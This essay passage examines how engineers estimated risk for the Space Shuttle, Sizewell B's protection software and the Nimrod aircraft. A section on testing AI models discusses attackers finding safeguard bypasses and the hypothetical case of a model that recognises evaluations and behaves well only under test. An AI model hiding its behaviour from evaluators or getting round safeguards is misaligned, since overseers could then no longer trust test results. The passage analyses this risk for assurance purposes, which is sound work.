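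The National Research Council found no consistent criteria for approving or rejecting a waiver. The rationales came mainly from the engineers responsible for the design and tended to defend it, "sometimes ignoring significant evidence to the contrary". At the meetings the auditors attended, a waiver appeared to pass if nobody raised a point that needed further work.

### The joint that destroyed Challenger

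The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments. At each joint between segments, two rubber O-rings were supposed to hold back the burning gas, the second as a backup to the first. In a 1977 pressure test, the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, found that the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other under pressure when they should have closed up. The backup ring could therefore lose contact with the metal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected, and in a January 1979 memo they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, found no reply to the memo.

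The joint went onto the list in November 1980 as Criticality 1R, although the entry included a warning that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. After more tests, Marshall raised the grade to Criticality 1 in December 1982. The new entry listed the effect of a leak as "loss of mission, vehicle and crew" and described hot gas burning through the metal until the case burst.

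The higher grade meant that the joint no longer met the fail-safe rule and needed a waiver. A NASA headquarters official signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight. He later told the commission that people in the programme had thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had". Several managers still believed that the backup would work except when a joint's dimensions happened to combine badly. The commission found that Marshall's problem-tracking records still listed the joint as 1R after the accident.

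A Thiokol engineer wrote the rationale for keeping the joint, citing successful motor firings, the Shuttle flights so far and tests of 1,076 joints on the Titan III, an older rocket with a similar design. The National Research Council noted what he had left out, including important differences between the two designs, O-ring erosion on both the Titan and the second Shuttle flight, and a failure during a burst test. Nobody updated the rationale as the damage accumulated. The commission's flight records show erosion, escaping gas or signs of heat at the booster seals on two of the first nine flights and on 12 of the next 15. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance admitted to the commission that the trend "just jumps off the page at you" when the data are put together properly, which his staff had not done.

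One likely cause of the trend was a safety test in which technicians forced air between the O-rings to check for leaks. In 1984 NASA raised the standard test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The air could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, and on launch those holes let jets of hot gas through.

Thiokol defended the joint by estimating that gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches and showing in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a similar joint at a booster's nozzle lost 0.171 inches from its first ring, although the predicted maximum there was 0.070. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem is serious enough to justify not launching, but did not tell senior managers outside Marshall, and the flights continued.

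Challenger took off on 28 January 1986 with its booster joints at an estimated 31°F (about −1°C), 22°F colder than on any earlier launch. Gas burned through one in the right booster, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch.

NASA had identified this failure, given it the most serious grade and correctly described its effect more than three years earlier, so a longer list would have made no difference. The agency had no rule for when the evidence against an item was strong enough to stop flying it, which meant it could list a failure and still come to accept it. A reviewer who checks that every entry in a failure list has an answer also needs to ask what would make that answer unacceptable and whether anyone has reviewed it since it was written.

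### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

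The managers' figure had very little support. Feynman traced their reasoning to a 1985 NASA document on the danger of launching a plutonium power source. In it, NASA argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA also contrasted the "numerical probability usage" of uncrewed programmes with the "engineering judgment" of crewed ones, yet the engineers judged failure to be a thousand times more likely than the managers did.

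The engineers based their figure on experience with the hardware. It did not come from a PRA either, but flight records supported it. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that very careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. The Shuttle needed two such boosters, so if each failed once in 50 flights, NASA would have had to cut their failure rate by a factor of about 4,000 to reach one in 100,000, even if nothing else on the vehicle could fail. Feynman interviewed the engineers after the accident, and the accident may have made them more pessimistic, but hindsight would hardly affect a count of failures over nearly 2,900 flights.

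Estimates of main engine failure varied just as widely. Feynman reported one in 100,000 from NASA's managers, one in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, one in 300 from engineers at Marshall and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. He based his own rough calculation on the engines' record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. If one more unforeseen problem appeared in the next 250,000 seconds, and a mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, the rate would be one in 500 per engine per mission, before counting the problems engineers already knew about. Feynman stated these inputs, so a critic could dispute any of them.

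Nobody could do that with the managers' figure of one in 100,000, because it had no inputs. This made it worse than no number. A manager who reads only "loss of mission, vehicle and crew" has to ask how likely that is. If the manager also believes the chance is one in 100,000, that question seems to be answered, and each new piece of damage can be treated as a minor departure from a very safe record.

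A safety estimate can be unreliable even when it is based on a formula. NASA's mathematical model of O-ring erosion assumed that the depth varied as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the rubber. Analysts chose 0.58 to fit data from a similar material, but some of the measurements were twice the fitted value or half of it. Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which it failed in a test. Feynman objected that the designers had intended no erosion at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

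### More than 4,000 items with no ranking

Before the accident, the Shuttle had 2,369 items in the two most serious grades, Criticality 1 and 1R. NASA then repeated the analysis under stricter rules, which covered every component individually and included pressure vessels for the first time. By November 1987 the total was 4,686. The National Research Council found no formal ranking within either grade. NASA managers tended to argue that all these failures would be equally catastrophic and so deserved equal attention.

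The auditors thought this could make the Shuttle less safe, because managers' time is limited and some failures were much more likely than others. On the flights before Challenger, 56 Criticality 1 failures had occurred on the orbiter, the part of the Shuttle that carries the crew, and none had produced the worst effect. In nuclear PRAs, analysts typically identified several million sequences that could melt the core, but five to ten of them made up 90% of the risk.

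An illustration in the National Research Council report shows how far a grade can depart from the risk. The first failure has no backup, so it is Criticality 1. It happens once in 1,000 missions and destroys the vehicle one time in 100:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

The second has a backup, so it gets the milder grade of 1R. But the main part fails once in 100 missions, the backup then fails about 6% of the time, and losing both always destroys the vehicle:

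0.01 × 0.06 × 1 = 0.0006.

The item with the milder grade is 60 times more dangerous.

NASA responded to early criticism with a ranking procedure that used words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The auditors considered one failure that was likely to happen but unlikely to cause a disaster, and another that was unlikely to happen but likely to cause one. Readers can't tell from these words which failure is worse. If the first has a 0.01 probability of happening and a 0.01 probability of then causing a disaster, and the second has probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.5, the first is 20 times more dangerous. As these numbers show, "likely" and "unlikely" can also mean quite different probabilities in different columns of the same form.

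The list also had little influence on repairs. By the time of the audit, NASA had ordered 159 changes to be made before the next flight. The list and the related hazard analyses were the recorded source of only one of the 23 changes to the main engines and four of the 48 to the orbiter. Most of the changes dealt with problems engineers had known about from flights and tests before the accident.

The National Research Council recommended that NASA apply PRA to the Shuttle "at the earliest possible date", consider probability when granting waivers and hire more people trained in statistics. It also warned NASA not to let numerical analysis override sound technical judgement. NASA had begun trial PRAs on a few subsystems and planned to compare the results with its existing FMEA. The auditors objected that NASA should not judge the trials only by whether they found new failures, but should also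 ask whether a PRA would have improved its decisions about the failures it already knew of.

The booster joint was one of those, and an appendix to the audit estimates its risk from data on the flights before Challenger. The analysts fitted a curve relating O-ring erosion to temperature. At 70°F it gives each joint's first ring about a 3% chance of erosion, and at 31°F about 95%. From the flight record, they estimated that gas blew past an eroded first ring 29% of the time, and that the second ring was then eroded 29% of the time. No second ring had ever failed, so they left the chance that an eroded one would fail as an unknown. If it was one in four, the chance of losing a given joint at 31°F was

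0.95 × 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.25 ≈ 0.02.

With six such joints, the chance of losing at least one was about 11%. The same steps at 70°F give about 0.3%.

These figures are much less certain than they look. The curve extends 22 degrees below the coldest flight, the one-in-four figure is an assumption, and the analysts knew which part had failed before they started. They gave a range of 1% to 12%, which allows for the uncertainty in everything except the one-in-four figure. Even 1% is a thousand times the managers' figure for the whole vehicle. The calculation would also have given a manager a reason to wait for a warmer day, which the list could not.

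### The heat-shield tiles and Columbia

After Challenger, NASA funded Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University to analyse some part of the Shuttle's risk. She expected the agency to study the O-rings exhaustively, so she chose the tiles that protect the orbiter from the heat of re-entry. "Let's try to get the next one," she told Stanford News. NASA received her report in December 1990.

The orbiter had roughly 25,000 tiles, and losing one in the wrong place could destroy it, so a grade based on the worst effect gave technicians little help in choosing which to inspect first. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1994), in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each:

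- that a tile comes off, because debris hits it or because it was badly bonded;
- that neighbouring tiles follow;
- that heat burns through the skin beneath a gap of that size;
- that the burn-through disables a system the orbiter needs to survive.

Because of the last step, the hottest tiles are not necessarily the most important. Suppose that tiles in two zones are equally likely to come off. In the hotter zone, losing a tile leads to burn-through half the time, but only 1% of burn-throughs disable a vital system, so each lost tile has a 0.5% chance of disabling one. In the cooler zone, burn-through follows only 10% of the time, but a vital system lies directly underneath and fails in half of those cases, so the chance is 5%, ten times as high.

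The study found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, according to *Space shuttle risk assessment again available from Operations Research Association* (2003), a press release from INFORMS, the professional society that published the study. On average, a tile in that group carried about 32 times the risk of a tile elsewhere. Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) reports that managers at the Kennedy Space Center ran special tests on some zones as a result.

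On 1 February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken a carbon panel on the front edge of the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had modelled this kind of accident, in which debris damages the heat shield and leads to burn-through, but their study was about the tiles, not the carbon panels.

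Foam had struck the heat shield on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance issue, much as it had treated O-ring erosion as acceptable. The fail-safe rule did not help, because it exempted the heat shield, along with the main structure and pressure vessels. There was also a good probability estimate for the tiles, but it did not require anyone to stop foam from falling off the tank.

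### Two losses in 135 flights

NASA gradually began to use probabilities. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, describe quantitative methods as gaining acceptance there, and the agency later built and repeatedly revised a probabilistic risk assessment of the whole Shuttle. Near the end of the programme, its analysts estimated the risk of earlier flights by removing from the model the improvements made since 1981. They put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at about one in 10 on an early flight and about one in 90 on one of the last.

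NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The first, Challenger, was lost on the 25th flight. If the risk had been one in 10 on each flight up to then, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles, and had about a 27% chance of losing no more than one. At a risk of one in 90 per flight, NASA would have lost 1.2 Shuttles on average over the remaining 110 flights, and it lost one. This agreement only modestly supports the model, because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built it.

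The flight record distinguishes much more clearly between the two estimates that Feynman reported. If the engineers' estimate of one in 100 had applied to every flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 39%. With the managers' estimate of one in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

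## Sizewell B's protection software and the limits of testing

The Shuttle's flight record showed which estimate of its risk was more accurate only after two accidents. A nuclear regulator has to decide whether a reactor is safe enough before it starts. In the early 1990s, the regulator had to judge whether new software at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor, would shut the reactor down when needed. The plant's safety case required a specific failure probability, and the experts could not agree that the evidence supported it.

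### Two ways to shut down the reactor

Sizewell B has two protection systems. The primary system uses computers and guards against all faults, while the secondary system has no computers and guards against the more likely ones, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989). The primary system runs identical copies of its software on four channels. This helps if a chip fails, but a programming mistake would affect all four.

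Engineers rate such a system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when the reactor needs it. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) gives the target for both systems together as one failure in 10 million demands. The first plan allotted one in 10,000 to the software and one in 1,000 to the backup. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported one in 10,000 for the software, so a review re-examined the safety case for the whole plant. It concluded that the backup was ten times more reliable than previously thought, and that the software therefore needed only one in 1,000.

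Either pair of figures gives a combined failure probability of one in 10 million only if the two systems fail independently. If one in 1,000 of the software's failures had a cause that also disabled the backup, the combined probability would be about eleven times the target. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports that common-cause failures, rather than random breakdowns, limited the reliability engineers could claim for the two systems.

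The best reason to trust the backup was its simplicity. In an official study group's report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) argue that backing up one piece of software with another improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. They think only a very simple backup can justify a claim to be free of some kinds of design fault. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* criticises a similar calculation for another system, whose assessors multiplied failure probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in 100. The assessors believed each figure was pessimistic enough to cover any modest dependence between the two channels, but pessimism about each channel doesn't show how often both fail together.

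The regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, would not let the software operate until the plant's owner had made an acceptable safety case, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*. The inspectorate did not think existing techniques could prove a numerical reliability for this kind of software, so it asked for several separate lines of qualitative evidence. Some concerned how the supplier had produced the software, and others came from an independent examination of the finished program. The owner put about as much effort into this examination as the supplier had put into development. Analysts used a tool called MALPAS to check the code without running it, as Ward (1993) records in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*.

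The regulators accepted the figure of one in 1,000 on this evidence. Engineers did not run extensive tests that were statistically representative of real emergencies until after the reactor was licensed. The results supported the figure with high confidence, but came too late to inform the decision.

In Littlewood's reconstruction, the regulators had some confidence in one in 10,000, but not enough, so they claimed one in 1,000 and treated it as true. He considered them honest and extremely competent, but objected that nobody could say how confident they were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be.

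### What passing every test shows

Suppose software fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is very small, an unbroken run of passes is good evidence that the true failure probability is below p. An assessor can claim this with confidence C when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, or n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, n is about 3,000. A system that failed on average once in 1,000 demands would get through 3,000 tests without a failure less than 5% of the time. The times in the last column are based on Littlewood and colleagues' report that a test of the Sizewell B software took about five minutes on average.

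| Failure probability to rule out | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Time for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 44 years |

The formula also shows why a clean operating record is weak evidence of reliability when a system rarely has to act. Littlewood said in 2007 that nobody had reported a software failure at Sizewell B. But ten successful demands, for example, would rule out only failure probabilities above about 26%.

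Leveson and Thomas's objection that software doesn't fail at random does not rule out such a calculation. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance which circumstances will trigger a failure or when they will arise, and the probability describes that uncertainty. The tests must therefore present each kind of demand as often as it would occur in real operation. The assessors also need a perfect "oracle", the procedure for deciding whether the software passed, because any failure it misses counts as a pass.

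Statistical testing has since become part of the safety case itself in Britain. EDF Energy's (2012) safety report for the reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point C includes it among the independent checks on the software. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2024) described testing as a significant part of the justification for the plant's protection software.

### One failure in a billion hours

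Aviation authorities require much higher reliability than Sizewell B needed, usually less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical equipment on airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this demand is not absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

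For a system that runs continuously, the formula becomes e^(−λt) ≤ 1 − C, where λ is the failure rate and t is the time on test. Ruling out a rate of one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reached a similar conclusion for a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. One such system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

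Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement still requires long testing, because the gains diminish. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system treated this way, the total time on test rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

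Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, suppose that each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, the chance of two failing together in any given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Independence is hard to defend because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how often versions fail together would take as much testing as measuring the software's reliability directly.

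A good record on earlier projects helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the method still has a one in 12 chance of failing on the next project.

The software may still be reliable, because software can be far more reliable than anyone can demonstrate before it enters service. Littlewood cites estimates, made after years of use, of about one accident-causing software failure per 10 million hours for each aircraft system.

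Engineers disagree about what to do in that situation. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe colleagues who reject probabilities for design faults because they think such numbers invite self-delusion. Others defend aviation's practice of certifying software for following good development methods, without estimating how often it will fail, on the grounds that a failure probability of one in a billion cannot be proved. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of methods to another must believe that it leads to fewer accidents, which is already a claim about probability. Their reply is persuasive, but it does not give a regulator a number precise enough to compare with a limit.

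### Adding an expert's judgement

Bayes' theorem offers a way to combine test results with other evidence, but it requires a starting belief about every possible failure probability. Few engineers can supply one. Bishop and colleagues ask for much less. In their main example, an expert says only that he is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. They then assume the worst about everything he left unsaid, which is why they call the method conservative. They treat the 99% as if the failure probability were exactly 0.0005, and the other 1% as if the software always failed. For a bound y and a doubt x, the worst case is

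y(1 − x) + x.

With these figures, the result is about 0.0105, which is 21 times the expert's bound. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. The same formula shows a weakness in the informal reasoning at Sizewell B, which went from "probably better than one in 10,000" to "treat it as one in 1,000". To take that step safely on judgement alone, an assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the true figure is better than one in 10,000.

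Passing tests quickly lowers the worst case, because software that always fails would not pass even one. After 50 passes, the worst case is 0.000573. Without the expert's judgment, 50 passes would rule out only failure probabilities above about 6%, so the conclusion depends mostly on his initial confidence. If he had started with 90% confidence, the worst case after 50 passes would be about 0.0013, more than twice as high.

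However many tests the software passes, the worst case in this example never falls below 0.0005. To lower it further, the expert could state how confident he is that the failure probability is below some much smaller figure, but people are very poor at judging such extremes. He could instead give some probability that the software contains no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable judging whether a very simple program, backed by formal checks, is free of faults.

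These methods suit a target like Sizewell B's, but they do not justify the one-in-a-billion claim. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand hours. That person essentially has to believe the system has that chance before testing begins.

British regulators also ask for arguments with independent "legs", for example one based on tests and another on mathematical verification of the code, so that if an assumption behind one leg is false, the other can still support the claim. Littlewood modelled such an argument and found that a second leg sometimes gave a respectable increase in confidence, but that in some cases adding good evidence reduced it. With one set of starting beliefs, more than 17,000 passed tests cut confidence in a one-in-1,000 claim from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the unbroken run of passes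 made it more likely that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, was defective. Littlewood wasn't sure this would happen in practice but saw no good reason to rule it out.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply a similar idea to any argument that a disaster is very unlikely. A calculated probability holds only if the theory, the model and the arithmetic behind it are sound. The overall probability is

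P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would then be one in 1,000:

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011.

The result is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the original estimate. Refining the calculation would hardly change this, because the total would still be 1 in 100,000 even if the developer cut the calculated risk to zero.

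The one-in-1,000 figure is the weak point of the correction, because the reviewer has to estimate how dangerous the system would be if the best available argument about it were wrong. Bishop and colleagues' formula makes the extreme assumption that the system is certain to fail if the argument is flawed. A reviewer who thought the system would be just as safe in that case would make no correction. The figure depends partly on the design. Sizewell B's hard-wired backup reduced the harm that would follow if everyone had misjudged the software, which no amount of software testing could do.

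### Testing AI models

Developers can test an AI model far faster than engineers could test Sizewell B's software. Three million representative requests without a harmful response would support a failure probability below one in a million with 95% confidence. But a popular model is in constant use, while a reactor seldom needs its protection system. At 100 million requests a day, a failure probability of one in a million would still allow 100 harmful responses daily. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that with fast simulation, the test equipment and the oracle (the means of judging whether each output is correct) become the weaker part of the evidence. For an AI model, the oracle is often another model or a hurried human grader.

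The assumption that tests represent real use is harder to defend. Nuclear engineers know which emergencies a reactor can face and roughly how often each occurs, but developers of a general-purpose model don't know what people will ask it to do next year. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 ordinary conversations and once in 1,000 tasks in which it acts on its own. If such tasks make up 1% of its use, the average failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. If they grow to half of its use, the rate rises to about 50 in 100,000, even though the model hasn't changed. The Ariane 5 rocket failed in this way when software reused from Ariane 4 ran in launch conditions it wasn't designed for.

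Attackers undermine the statistics more directly because they search for inputs that cause failure. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might occur in one random request in a billion, so three million ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported in December 2025 that every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time its experts needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. For this kind of threat, hours of expert effort are a more useful measure than failures per request.

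Reactor software also cannot tell a test from an emergency and behave differently, but an AI model may be able to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't show that the model acted on this possibility or hid anything, but it does mean that a reviewer can no longer assume the model would behave the same way outside the test.

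In the pessimistic case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects one 96% of the time, only 4% of the tests reveal anything about its ordinary behaviour. Supporting a failure probability of one in 1,000 would then take about 75,000 passed tests instead of 3,000. Even 75,000 would be enough only if the remaining 4% resemble real use and the model's stated reasoning includes every suspicion it has.

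If the model always recognises a test, more testing doesn't help. Suppose a reviewer begins with a 90% belief that a model is safe, a 9% belief that it is unsafe in ways that tests would expose, and a 1% belief that it is unsafe but behaves well in every test. Enough passes eliminate the 9%. The belief that the model is hiding its behaviour then rises from 1% to 1.1% and stays there however many more tests the model passes. To reduce it, the reviewer needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests, such as evidence from examining its internal workings. The developer can also limit the damage with a safeguard that would still work if the model were unsafe, as the owners of Sizewell B did with the hard-wired backup.

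## The Nimrod safety case and the charge of confirmation bias

Almost everyone who worked on the safety case for the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, already believed the aircraft was safe. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) therefore had no argument like the one at Sizewell B, where experts disagreed over whether the evidence supported a particular failure probability. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Critics of safety cases often cite the disaster as evidence that writing one encourages authors to look for reassurance.

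### A safety case for a 30-year-old aircraft

The Nimrod, a derivative of the Comet airliner, entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. In September 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems, which had absorbed the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave later investigated their work in an official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

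The work centred on a hazard log, a register of every hazard the analysts have identified. Each entry describes the hazard, the accidents it could cause and the safeguards against them. Assessors rate the severity and likelihood of each accident, usually in words, and combine the two ratings into a class of risk. An entry stays open until someone has dealt with the hazard. A hazard log is therefore a failure list with a rough, verbal estimate of likelihood.

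BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the inquiry's summary. Many of these had only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of the company's reports. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, failed to read the reports carefully, and then rated the outstanding hazards itself.

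The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have corrected many of the mistakes. But operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

### The fire on XV230

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the accident the biggest loss of British service personnel in a single incident in theatre since the Falklands War.

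The fire started in a dry bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank, through which a duct carried hot air from the engines. Designers had created the danger in three steps. In about 1969 they fitted the duct, in about 1979 they added an air-conditioning unit that drew hot air through it, and in about 1989 they installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment.

Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. The fuel would have left the aircraft through a blow-off valve ahead of the bay, run back along the fuselage and seeped in through joints and seals. A leaking fuel coupling inside the bay was the second most likely source.

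If the fuel did overflow, the accident could have happened without any part of the aircraft breaking. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that the valve and the duct would both have been working as designed. An engineer who asked only how each part could fail would have missed this accident, as well as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. But fuel had escaped from the same valve and re-entered the fuselage on earlier flights, so evidence of the danger was available.

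### Hazard H73

BAE Systems had identified the danger of a catastrophic fire at the duct and recorded it as Hazard H73, but left it open and unclassified. The project team later rated the risk "Tolerable". The team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the assessors had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable". According to Army Technology, he said they should have graded it higher, which would have required further action.

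The manual compares the safety case with the real aircraft and shows that several of the statements that made a fire seem unlikely were false.

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
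| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover some parts |
| A system in the bay would detect and suppress a fire | The bay had no such system |

A leak every fortnight is 26 a year. At a rate of one per million flying hours, the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year to produce that many leaks, which would take nearly 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. This comparison overstates the mismatch if the assessors meant the rate for each coupling separately. But even if every Nimrod had 500 couplings, six aircraft would have had to fly around the clock all year to produce that many leaks.

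The list and the verbal probability therefore both failed. The list omitted the route from the blow-off valve to the dry bay, and the mitigation for the fire hazard relied on protection that did not exist. The rating "Improbable" suggested that someone had assessed the likelihood, but a quick check of the maintenance records would have shown that it was wrong.

Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the fleet had flown 10,000 hours a year, 30 years without an explosion in the dry bay would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one in 100,000 flying hours. The aircraft had also changed over those years, and the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old at the time of the assessment.

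### Arguing that a system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, criticises safety cases mainly because the task of arguing that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. She develops this criticism in papers including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). Engineers given this task will look for evidence that the system is safe, and may explain away signs that it isn't. She proposes asking safety engineers to show that the system is unsafe instead. If they try hard and fail, that failure is better evidence of safety than a collection of favourable facts.

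Haddon-Cave found that safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined why hazards might make it unsafe, and he called the results self-fulfilling prophecies. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match his.

The Nimrod's history supports her only in part. Confirmation bias explains why nobody questioned the imaginary fire-suppression system or the leak rate, but it explains less well why 40% of the hazards were left open, since a biased analyst would have found a reason to close them. Failing to read a report and concealing unfinished work are more ordinary faults than confirmation bias. The belief that the aircraft was safe also came before the safety case, and an assessor told to prove the Nimrod unsafe could have been just as careless.

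The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* goes further and reports that the inquiry identified the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. The inquiry's summary supports a narrower conclusion. The design flaws were decades old, and Haddon-Cave thought a safety case prepared with skill and care would have exposed them and prevented the loss. He did believe the MOD's system had produced a culture of "paper safety", in which glossy documents gave people false confidence.

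Evidence from other industries is thin. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin asked why the specialists who assess civil aircraft don't suffer from the bias just as badly. A contributor to another discussion there, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that had submitted the same case for the same equipment under both safety-case rules and ordinary certification, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated the case. These comparisons suggest that safety cases may be no worse than ordinary certification, but both could be biased. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases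 work as a tool for regulators.

### The safety-assurance field's reply

The safety assurance specialists Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, but reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. A case that engineers begin early enough can still change the design.

Tim Kelly of the University of York wrote in a 2008 article, which Haddon-Cave recommended as compulsory reading, that engineers who start the safety case after finishing the design may discover a problem when it is too expensive to fix. They then write what Kelly called an "apologetic safety case", which explains why the system is acceptable despite the problem. Kelly also warned against claiming that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and simply referring the reader to the hazard log. In the Nimrod's case, a reader who followed such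 a reference at handover would have found hazard H73 open and unclassified. A reader who followed it later would have found H73 rated "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave called flawed and unrealistic.

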